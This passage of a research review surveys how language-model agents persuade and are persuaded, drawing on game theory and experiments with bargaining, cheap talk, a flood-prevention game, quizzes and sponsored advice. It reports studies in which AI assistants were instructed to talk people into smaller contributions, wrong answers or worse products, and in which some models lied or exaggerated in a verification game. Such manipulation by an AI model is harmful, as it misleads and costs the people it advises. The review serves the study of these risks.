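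Refusing everything is also the best strategy in this game, because the recipient's only aim is to keep the money. But in the strike, workers who refused every proposal would miss a gain they could all share. A recipient in a mixed-motive setting has to tell good proposals from bad ones, and training it only on refusals gives it no practice at this.

### Where the recipient has other reasons to agree

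The extraction games are zero-sum, and the persuader can offer only stories that the recipient cannot check in return for the money. Sadab and colleagues point out that some of the difference between recipients may also come from how strictly they follow the instruction to keep the money. They suggest that a neutral instruction, such as to give whatever seems reasonable, might narrow the gap, but they have not tried one.

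*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) did vary the recipient's instructions, in a setting where agreeing does not mean handing over money. One agent played a prison guard whose task was to keep order, and the other played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Some guards were told to be abusive and others to be respectful, while some prisoners were told to be rebellious and others to be peaceful. In other conversations, neither agent was given a personality. Both agents ran on the same model, and human readers judged whether the prisoner got what it wanted.

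Among prisoners who tried, success depended heavily on the guard's personality. Compared with agents that had no set personality, a peaceful prisoner's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about three times as high with a respectful guard and 76 percent lower with an abusive one. The odds were therefore roughly 13 times as high with the respectful guard as with the abusive one. The prisoner's personality mattered much less. Peaceful prisoners had about 1.7 times the odds of rebellious ones when the guard was respectful, and almost the same odds when the guard was abusive.

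This result is useful support for the recipient view because the researchers chose the guards' personalities and could see the effect of changing them, whereas the extraction tournaments mostly compared models that differed in many ways. But telling a guard to be abusive is close to telling it to say no, so the result may show less about models' own dispositions than about how much the outcome depends on whoever writes the recipient's instructions.

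What the prisoner asked for mattered too. With both agents running on Llama 3, prisoners got the extra hour in 65 percent of valid conversations and escaped in 3 percent. Most Llama 3 prisoners whose goal was escape never tried to persuade the guard, which accounts for much of that difference. Among prisoners who did try, across the three models that could keep to their roles, the odds of success were still 9.3 times higher for the extra hour than for escape. Dividing the influence on outcomes between the persuader and the recipient would miss the effect of the request's size, which doesn't belong to either alone. The extraction games leave the amount open, so a persuader who asks for less may do better for reasons that have little to do with eloquence.

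Campedelli and colleagues later added GPT-4.1, and the version published in 2025 analyses 1,600 of 2,400 conversations after excluding two models that often confused the roles. The pattern became stronger. FBK, the Italian research institute where several of the researchers work, summarises the final results in *I Want to Break Free!* (2026). A request for yard time was 35 times more likely to succeed than an attempt to escape, and an abusive guard reduced the prisoner's chances by 91 percent. These figures are probably based on odds ratios again.

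*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) tested persuasion with no resource to protect. The researchers gave eight models moral dilemmas in which either choice was defensible, then had another model argue for the opposite choice. Here too, the models varied far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B switched in almost half of the dilemmas. These are old models, but the result suggests that the October finding doesn't depend entirely on the instruction to keep $100.

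Even an easily persuaded recipient may resist when it has good reason to. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B try to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku's average probability of choosing a given action shifted by 0.49 in the ambiguous dilemmas and by 0.06 in the clear ones. An agent can therefore look easy or hard to persuade depending on the questions researchers choose.

Bargaining over a price is closer to a mixed-motive setting, since both sides can gain from a sale. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate prices, with the buyer opening by asking for a discount. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points. This again suggests that the party who receives the request has more influence.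 But both sides make arguments in a negotiation, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. GPT-3.5 was also the weakest negotiator in both roles, so these comparisons may not hold for stronger partners.

### Where the persuader's approach matters

Some evidence goes against this view. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over a chair, a rental and a job. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, where the parties could trade concessions on different issues, they also earned more points overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warmer agents claimed less of the value and more dominant agents claimed more.

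An agent's manner thus seems to matter when the other side can benefit from agreeing. The entrants chose their agents' instructions, so warm agents may also have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how well prepared they were. Vaccaro and colleagues did not estimate how much of the variance came from each side either, so their results show that the persuader's approach can matter, but not whether it matters more than the recipient's.

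Wording can also affect a recipient that wants to buy something. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how strongly a seller's claims affected AI shopping agents by finding the price difference that would have the same effect on their choices. A weak claim that a product was popular had the same effect as a price difference of about 1 percent, and a very strong claim had the same effect as one of about 21 percent. Claims that the product was scarce had little effect. One change of wording failed in the October tournament, but a different change can work in another setting.

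Which wording works may still depend on the recipient. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), simulated businesses used false endorsements and false claims of popularity to attract customers' agents. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted these tactics, while two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to the businesses that used them. This fits the distillation result, in which better persuasion improved results against recipients that were open to it.

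An organiser who can choose whom to approach can take advantage of such differences. The strike needs only three workers, so choosing the three most willing may achieve more than improving the speech. Researchers who compared this organiser with one who had to approach everybody might mistake its good choice of recipients for persuasive skill.

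## The view that interested speakers are rightly disbelieved

A recipient may ignore a message because it knows what the persuader wants. If an organiser would promise victory however weak the strike looked, workers learn nothing from the promise about their chances and are right to ignore it. On this view, agents often fail to persuade because recipients reason correctly about the persuader's motives, and better wording wouldn't help.

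An experiment can distinguish justified doubt from habitual refusal by varying how far the persuader's interests conflict with the recipient's. A recipient with good reasons for doubt should become easier to persuade as the persuader's interests move closer to its own, while one that refuses by habit turns everyone down.

### What a biased persuader can credibly say

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and makes a claim the recipient cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a message can convey when interests partly conflict. In their model, the persuader (the "sender") knows something that the recipient (the "receiver") does not. The persuader sends a message, and the recipient then takes an action that affects both of them.

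Suppose a contractor knows what share *ω* of a client's budget a job needs. To the client, *ω* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The client decides what share *a* to spend. The client wants *a* to equal *ω*, while the contractor wants it to equal *ω* + *b*, where *b*, the contractor's bias, is 0.1. Each loses the square of the difference between *a* and the share they want.

The contractor can't credibly state the exact share. If the client believed every figure, a contractor whose job needed 0.5 would say 0.6. A client who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the contractor would say 0.7, and so on.

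A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the contractor says only whether the job is small (*ω* below some cut-off *t*) or large (*ω* above it). The client's best response is to spend the midpoint of the range, which is *t*/2 for a small job and (1 + *t*)/2 for a large one. The contractor has no reason to lie if a contractor exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between the two, which requires its preferred amount to lie halfway between them:

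*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], so *t* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the client spends 0.15 on a small job or 0.65 on a large one. A contractor at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. Contractors below 0.3 prefer 0.15 and those above prefer 0.65, so each does best by telling the truth.

The contractor can't credibly be any more precise than this. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three ranges would then need a total length of more than 1.2, but the total available is only 1. With a bias of 0.01, seven ranges fit. As the bias rises to one quarter, the cut-off falls to zero. At that bias or above, the contractor can convey nothing, so the client spends 0.5 whatever the contractor says.

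Both sides would do better if the contractor could credibly state the exact share. The client's average squared error is about 0.083 with no message and 0.031 with the two-way message, and it would be zero if the client knew the exact share. The contractor's average loss is always the client's plus *b*², so it would fall by the same amount.

Even when informative communication is possible, it may not happen. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the persuader's messages carry no information and the recipient ignores them.

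If a recipient can only say yes or no and the persuader always wants a yes, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the recipient ignores them. The fundraisers in the extraction games were nearly in this position, because they wanted the money however deserving the cause was. Recipients still gave them about a fifth of the money. Unless the recipients cared about the causes, they were too trusting. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls this error credulity, meaning that recipients know a persuader's incentives but still trust its messages too much.

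A persuader who always wants a yes can still be believed when comparing two options. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who gains equally from selling either, and so has no reason to lie about which one suits the buyer better. If the values of each product and of buying nothing are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this advice benefits the buyer and raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

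### What makes a message credible

Recipients can learn from an interested speaker when they can check the evidence, even if the speaker chooses whether to show it. Suppose used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and a seller can show or withhold an inspection report but cannot fake one. If buyers assume that a car without a report is average, sellers of cars above 50 will show theirs. The remaining cars then average 25, so sellers of cars above 25 show theirs too, and this continues until only the worst cars lack a report. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein note in *Verification Required* (2026) that this works less well when checking is expensive or some facts can't be verified, because silence may then have an innocent explanation.

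In reviewing earlier research, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a persuader can also gain credibility from a good record or the prospect of future dealings. If a lie earns a supplier $10 today but costs it $2 on every later deal, the lie pays only if fewer than five deals remain. An agent that deals with a stranger only once has no such reason to be honest.

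Persuaders can also commit in advance to how they will disclose information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and initially thinks that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

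If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones:

chance of a guilty result = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half the defendants with a guilty result are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and by assumption she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She is no better off than she would be without an investigation, because acquitting everyone would also be right 70 percent of the time.

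If the prosecutor could report any result regardless of what the investigation found, a guilty result would mean nothing and the judge would acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication serves a persuader better than this kind of commitment. No prosecutor, however eloquent, could therefore get this judge to convict more than 60 percent of defendants. When recipients are rational, a low persuasion score may be close to the best possible.

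This kind of commitment exists in practice. US law requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and leading medical journals publish a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A software company that offers a free trial lets customers test the product themselves. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* illustrates partial commitment with the example of a central bank that issues a report, which a political leader sometimes dictates. The bank's credibility is the probability that the leader has not dictated the report.

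With commitment, closer interests don't always lead to more information. If the judge were willing to convict at a 40 percent chance of guilt, her interests would be closer to the prosecutor's. But the prosecutor could then choose an investigation that points to guilt for 75 percent of defendants, including more of the innocent ones, so the judge would learn less. The prediction that trust falls as interests diverge therefore applies most clearly to cheap talk.

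Language models vary in how well they handle games of this kind. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models in 62 settings where theory gives a clear answer, and only o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, came close enough to pass. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models came closer to the theory in choosing what to disclose, and that a persuader's gains depended heavily on what the recipient already believed. These games give the persuader a way to commit. In an ordinary negotiation, an agent would first have to notice that it needed one. If it fails to offer evidence or a guarantee that is available, it lacks skill, even if the recipient is right to doubt the agent.

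### When a recipient can check only some claims

Many real messages mix claims the recipient can check with claims it can't. Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk to test how language models handle this. The persuader describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Each has 12 or 24 features, scored from 0 to 4, and the recipient can check half of them. A car buyer can check who legally owns the car, for example, but not how gently the last owner drove it.

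For some features, the persuader gains when the recipient estimates the true value correctly. For others, it gains whenever the estimate is high, whether or not it is true. Both sides know these incentives. A game has three steps:

1. The persuader sees every feature, chooses which to describe, and adds a short written statement. It pays for each claim.
2. The recipient pays to check some of the features, with a limit of two to four checks in the smaller games and three to eight in the larger ones. Some checks are unreliable.
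3. The recipient estimates every feature, including those the persuader left out. Its payoff is its accuracy minus the cost of its checks.

If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the persuader loses all its reward for that game, and the deduction for making claims still applies. The persuader therefore risks this penalty only when it lies about features that the recipient can check.

Five models from 2025 played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing at each size. The results for the larger games were:

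| Model | Payoff as persuader | Persuader's shortfall | Accuracy as recipient | Cost of checks | Payoff as recipient | Recipient's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
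| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Mahmud and colleagues calculated a recipient's shortfall by comparing its payoff in each game with the best payoff that any of the five models got from the same persuader in that game. They averaged these gaps for each persuader and reported the largest average. They calculated the persuaders' shortfalls the same way. They put the shortfall at roughly 15 to 50 percent for strong agents and concluded that there is considerable room for improvement.

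Nobody can calculate the best possible play for a game in open-ended language, so this benchmark could be too low or too high. It could be too low if all five models missed a better strategy. It could be too high because it is based on the winner of each game, chosen after the result is known. Even five equally skilled models would fall short of it, since a different one would get lucky each time.

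The recipients' payoffs suggest that they differed mainly in how much they spent on checks. All five were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 mini spent nearly four times as much as GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. Mahmud and colleagues also gave Grok advice, based on the best recipients' behaviour, on what to check and how much to spend. In the larger games, its checking costs fell by up to 18.7 percent and its payoff rose by about 6.5 percent, without loss of accuracy. A poor score as a recipient in MixTalk is therefore weak evidence that a model is gullible.

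Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that good persuaders tend to be poor recipients, and vice versa. Kimi and Gemini fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. With only five models, the pattern could easily be due to chance, and there was little connection between the two abilities in the extraction tournaments.

GPT-4.1 mini was the only persuader that never misstated a feature. It earned the least in the larger games, even though a judge model rated its justifications 3.98 out of 5 for how convincing they were, almost the same as Grok's 3.99. Recipients often couldn't tell an honest claim from a false one, so the other models' exaggerations may have lowered GPT-4.1 mini's payoff.

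To test how much credibility mattered, the researchers kept Grok as the persuader and GPT-5 mini as the recipient, but changed the rules. In one version, Grok could make any claim without penalty and the recipient could check nothing. Grok then lied and exaggerated much more. In another, the recipient learned the true value of every feature Grok chose to describe. Grok then mostly stopped lying about the features it described, and left out unfavourable ones.

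The recipient was most accurate when it learned the true values and least accurate when it could not check anything. It also became more suspicious as credibility fell, and rejected more true claims. This fits the view that recipients doubt messages for good reason, because a true claim is hard to believe when the sender faces no penalty for false ones. But Grok's messages changed along with the rules, so the recipient may have been reacting to less plausible claims. Showing it the same messages under each set of rules would separate the two explanations.

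### Does distrust follow the conflict of interest?

The MixTalk comparison varied credibility, while the two sides' incentives stayed the same. Hasani Balyani and colleagues varied the conflict of interest itself. They gave eight language models the persuader's role in the Crawford–Sobel game, told each model the state and its bias, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. They excluded one model, Llama 3.3 70B, from the combined results because it often broke the format. On a scale where 0 means that messages convey nothing and 1 means that they convey everything, the other seven scored:

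| Bias | Most ranges possible in theory | Most information in theory | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As theory predicts, the messages became less informative as the bias grew, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. The models usually stated the true value plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of their figures were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

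A recipient who ignored these messages because of the bias would lose a great deal of information, while one who believed the figures would do exactly what the persuader wanted. The right response is to subtract the bias. Experiments with people also suggest that some distrust is justified, but usually not complete distrust. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite studies in which people conveyed less information as their interests diverged, but often more than the theory predicts.

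However, this test used a statistical program instead of a recipient that made decisions. The program learned how each model's messages related to the true values, so it could remove any constant exaggeration. The persuader would have lost more by being vague with such a program than it did by being transparent. The models might be less open with a recipient they could fool.

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the recipients instead. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue dots than yellow dots there were in a noisy image. They then saw a number from another player who had counted an easier image with the same answer. The number was either the player's advice or the player's real answer, which the model had "spied" on. Both models changed their estimates less after advice than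 after spying. They also made larger changes when the players' rewards were cooperative than when they were competitive.

This comes close to testing the view directly, because the same model gave the advice while the conflict of interest varied, and trust fell as the conflict grew. However, the advice could also have changed with the rewards, which weakens the test. When the recipients reasoned step by step, they moved further towards the other player's number in every condition, so they were more trusting overall than people were in the original experiment.

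Another of the experiments kept the recommendation the same and varied only who made it. A stranger, neighbour, friend or lover recommended a financial, property or medical option, and stood to gain nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener took the advice. Ten models rated how good the option was likely to be. Wu and colleagues compared these ratings with a rational benchmark, in which the persuader weighs two rewards:

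combined reward = *λ* × listener's reward + (1 − *λ*) × persuader's reward

Here *λ* measures the persuader's goodwill, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The listener considers how likely this persuader is to recommend a bad option. For example, suppose half of all options are good and the persuader recommends every good one. If it never recommends a bad one, a recommended option is certain to be good. If it recommends half of the bad ones, a recommended option has a two-thirds chance of being good. If it recommends everything, the chance stays at one half.

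The ratings of four leading models without built-in reasoning followed the benchmark closely, with correlations from 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o. The reasoning models did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Correlations for three small models ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

This is the best evidence that recipients adjust their trust to a persuader's interests. But a correlation shows only that the ratings rise and fall with the benchmark, not whether they change by the right amount. A model that discounted every biased recommendation only a tenth as much as it should could still have a correlation near 1. Each model also rated all 16 persuaders in one conversation, which drew attention to the differences between them. A recipient who hears a single sales pitch can't make that comparison.

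The models did much worse with real advertisements. Wu and colleagues gave three of them transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, without the brand names, and asked about the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlation with the benchmark was below 0.2 for every model and prompt until the models were asked to consider the channel's motives, which raised it to 0.31 at best. The models generally did better with short transcripts, which suggests that other details distracted them.

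Differences in the test material may explain some of this drop. The payments in the invented cases ranged from nothing to $1,000, whereas every channel in the YouTube test had a sponsor. With less variation in the conflict of interest, the correlation could fall even if the models were just as careful. A transcript may also contain real information about the product that a sensible recipient should use but the benchmark leaves out.

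People also discount persuaders who stand to gain. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that people consider scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded. But conflict of interest doesn't explain all distrust. Everyone in a game of Diplomacy has much the same reasons to lie, yet players marked Cicero's messages as lies about twice as often as human players' messages.

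These experiments measured what messages conveyed or how recipients changed their estimates and ratings. None measured whether recipients accepted a deal or joined a collective effort as the persuader's stake changed. In a better test, researchers would send recipients the same proposal but tell them that the persuader earns nothing, a small commission or a large one if they agree. Some recipients would get no proposal, and others would get one whose claims they could check. If recipients are rightly sceptical, persuasion should weaken as the commission grows and recover when they can check the claims. If they refuse by habit, persuasion should be weak throughout. If the proposal itself is poor, it should fail even when the persuader has nothing to gain.

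## The view that agents already persuade well

Many of the failures described so far come from agents talking to other agents, or from older models. Language models have often changed the behavior of people with money at stake, sometimes more effectively than humans who were paid to persuade them. This suggests that agents have no general inability to persuade, and that their failures need a narrower explanation. Cicero's poor record of persuading people in Diplomacy is evidence against this view, but that evidence is limited to a 2022 system.

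### Talking a group into preventing a flood

The flood game that Møller and colleagues ran is the experiment with people that most resembles the strike. Each player has 10 tokens a round, and a group that contributes fewer than six per player has an 80 percent chance of losing the tokens its players kept. Players can't talk to one another, and they see only the group's total. A kept token is worth 5 cents, so if everyone gave exactly six every round, each player would earn a $1.00 bonus. The game is easier than the strike in one respect, because everyone can give the same amount, so nobody has to accept a worse deal than the others.

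The 307 games included control groups, whose players chose once per round, and groups whose players could revise a first choice after one of the following:

- A fixed message, which was one of five short texts urging high contributions.
- A chat with a general AI assistant, which knew the player's first choice and past contributions, and had instructions to make players give more or, in other groups, less.
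- A chat with a personalised AI assistant, which also knew how the player had divided imaginary money with a stranger in a nine-question test. To get cooperative players to give more, it appealed to duty. With individualistic players, it presented contributions as insurance for their own earnings.

| Condition | Games | Rounds reaching the threshold, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
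|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 51 | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, general | 50 | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 52 | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, general | 50 | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 52 | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

Over a whole game, the cooperative assistants raised the average contribution by about 0.3 tokens and the number of successful rounds, in which the group reached the threshold, by about 0.5. The selfish assistants lowered contributions by 0.7 to 0.9 tokens and the number of successful rounds by 1.2 to 1.7.

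Møller and colleagues give figures for whole games and plot each round on a graph. In the first round, the personalised cooperative assistant raised contributions and success the most, followed by the general one and then the fixed message. The selfish assistants had a stronger effect, especially the personalised one. The cooperative effects then faded, even though the assistant kept talking to players every round. The selfish effects remained significant throughout the game.

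The fixed-message groups did no better or worse than the control groups, so a second chance to choose probably doesn't explain why the cooperative AI groups did better, though the extra time might. Longer chats were associated with larger effects, but players who were already open to changing their minds may have chatted for longer.

### Why selfish appeals did more

The selfish assistant had an easier case to make to any one player. If a player who plans to give 6 tokens gives a seventh, she loses a token whenever her group would have reached the threshold anyway, as control groups did 75 percent of the time. The seventh token helps only if the group is otherwise exactly one short, in which case it raises her expected earnings from 0.8 tokens (a 20 percent chance of keeping 4) to 3. Even if every failing group had been just one token short, giving the seventh token would have lost her 0.75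 tokens on average and gained her only 0.55.

If she gives 5 tokens instead of 6, she gains a token when the group has one to spare and loses 3 when the group needed her sixth token to reach the threshold. At the control groups' success rate, she does better by giving 5 unless she thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that the group needs that token.

The same advice hurts players when all five take it. The selfish assistant usually suggested that a player contribute two or three fewer tokens, and five such cuts take 10 to 15 tokens out of the 30 the group needs. Players in the selfish groups earned 14 to 19 cents less than control players, so the advice served a player's private interest only if the others ignored it. The assistant also had instructions to play down the risk of a flood, so some players may have given less because they misjudged that risk rather than out of selfishness.

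The comparison between the two directions isn't quite fair, because the cooperative assistants typically asked for only one more token and had less room to change the outcome. Control groups succeeded in 3.75 of 5 rounds on average, which left 1.25 rounds to gain and 3.75 to lose. The cooperative assistants achieved 36 to 43 percent of the possible gain, and the selfish ones caused 32 to 46 percent of the possible loss. By this measure, neither direction was clearly easier.

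The selfish effects did last longer, but the game itself may be partly responsible. Møller and colleagues found that contributions generally depended on the previous round. A group that succeeds with tokens to spare has a reason to cut back. One player who had given 8 when the group reached 31 reasoned that giving 7 might still leave it at 30. When a group fails, its members see a low total and may stop trusting one another. Extra generosity may therefore decline after a success, and one failure may lead to another, regardless of what the assistant says.

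Players' dispositions also mattered. Among cooperative players, only the selfish assistants changed contributions relative to the control groups. The personalised cooperative assistant significantly raised contributions among individualistic players. Apparently, an appeal to give can work on people who put themselves first if it explains what they stand to gain.

### Experiments in which AI did not help

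Møller and colleagues cite five other studies in which AI had little or no effect on cooperation. They suggest this is because much of that research used AI to supply missing information or strategic advice, whereas their assistants made persuasive appeals. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it because none of their groups had an assistant that only gave information. Their assistants' effect on cooperation was also short-lived, so they might have reported little or no effect too if they had measured only the last few rounds.

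People might also cooperate less with an agent just because it is an AI, which would put any agent at a disadvantage in persuading them. The evidence is mixed. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, conclude that cooperation in groups of people and AI agents depends on how members behave rather than on which members are AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people playing two-player games became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions, but found no such reaction when people were unsure whether they were dealing with ChatGPT or a person.

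### Claude against paid persuaders

The flood game did not compare its assistants with human persuaders. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared language models with people who earned money by persuading. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were rewarded for accuracy. About a fifth worked alone. The rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, without knowing which. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

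| Share of answers that were right | Worked alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. These figures include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so a comparison with people who worked alone is more useful. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude caused mistakes on about 22 percent of the questions that people would otherwise have answered correctly, roughly twice the rate for human persuaders. When arguing for right answers, it corrected about 41 percent of the mistakes that people would otherwise have made, compared with 26 percent for human persuaders.

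Quiz takers did about as well with a persuader as without one. Averaged over the two kinds of question, they got 68.8 percent right with Claude and 70.2 percent with a human persuader, the same as people who worked alone. Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than humans on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question, mainly because fewer people followed its wrong advice.

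Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14, so part of its advantage may be that a model can produce more text in the time available. However, the use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" predicted success better than length did.

In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 persuaded significantly more often than the human persuaders from the first experiment only when arguing for wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some studies find that models match or beat people while others find that they do worse, and much of the variation depends on the context.

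### When somebody profits from the advice

Neither Claude nor the assistants in the flood game had a stake in the outcome, so their successes don't show that a party with a known stake, such as a union organiser, would succeed. But a language model has no use for money, so a stake can affect its persuasion only through its owner's instructions or by making recipients suspicious. The selfish assistants and the quiz's wrong answers show that models can persuade people to act against their own interests when told to, but not what happens when recipients know that somebody profits.

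Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with real payments. Investors in their online experiment decided how much to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers with different fees. One provider left the investor with more money however the market moved, but this was hard to see from the fees. A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini promoted one provider, chosen at random.

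Some investors knew the chatbot only as an AI adviser. Others learned that their bank provided it, and that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. The bonus was £2.50, and the bank participant got it if the investor picked the provider that the chatbot promoted. Investors didn't know the amount or which choice would trigger it. A further group got advice from human participants who earned the same commission, which the researchers also disclosed. The table shows how many investors chose the better provider:

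| Source of advice | When it promoted the better provider | When it promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better provider. Disclosing the bank's interest did not significantly change the chatbot's influence, but the estimates don't rule out a modest effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, disclosure could have reduced its total influence of about 29 points by up to about 9 points. In a smaller additional test, people who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but still had less influence.

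This experiment is the best evidence that an AI can persuade people who know that somebody on its side profits. But the investors had very little to lose. Under the payment formula, choosing the worse provider cost them at most about 9 pence on average, and often much less, while following the chatbot saved them the trouble of working out the fees.

Investors also trusted the bank's chatbot more than it deserved. Averaged over the two directions, about 63 percent of them chose the better provider, roughly the same as without advice. The chatbot's success may therefore be due as much to credulous investors as to skilled argument. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute its advantage over human advisers to better arguments, because a judge model rated its conversations as more persuasive. But the judge was also GPT-5 mini, so it may have favoured its own style.

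Shoppers also tended to choose products that an AI promoted. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book to keep. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed those books first, 26.8 percent of participants chose one. When the researchers told it to promote them, 61.2 percent did. With a warning to participants and a "Sponsored" label on the books, the figure was 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

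Here too, participants had little to lose by being persuaded. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. Participants could also swap their chosen book for $1, and more than 60 percent did so in every condition. It is much easier to talk someone out of a book they would trade for $1 than to persuade a worker to risk a day's pay.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. This may not contradict the shopping result, since the warning there could have had an effect too small for that experiment to detect.

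### Bargaining with people

When two sides bargain over a price, both know that one side's gain is the other's loss. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 bargained with students who were finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues, it took 46.2 percent, which was not significantly different from the students' share.

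Something other than the number of issues may explain the gap between these results. GPT-5 always played the buyer in the property task, which may have been the easier role, while the researchers assigned roles at random in the job-offer task. The students also received special coaching before the second task. In both tasks, they bargained for course credit, feedback and entry into a cash lottery, so they may have tried less hard than people negotiating their own salaries.

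GPT-5 was also good at finding mutual gains. In a different job negotiation, two copies of it achieved 96 percent of the maximum joint surplus, compared with 87 percent for 23 pairs of students. But two copies of one model may find it unusually easy to agree. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows why such comparisons need care. In one version of its trading game, people achieved 59 percent of the possible gains and language models up to 62 percent, but each group traded only with its own kind. The models made generous offers that other models usually accepted, and human opponents might have exploited that generosity.

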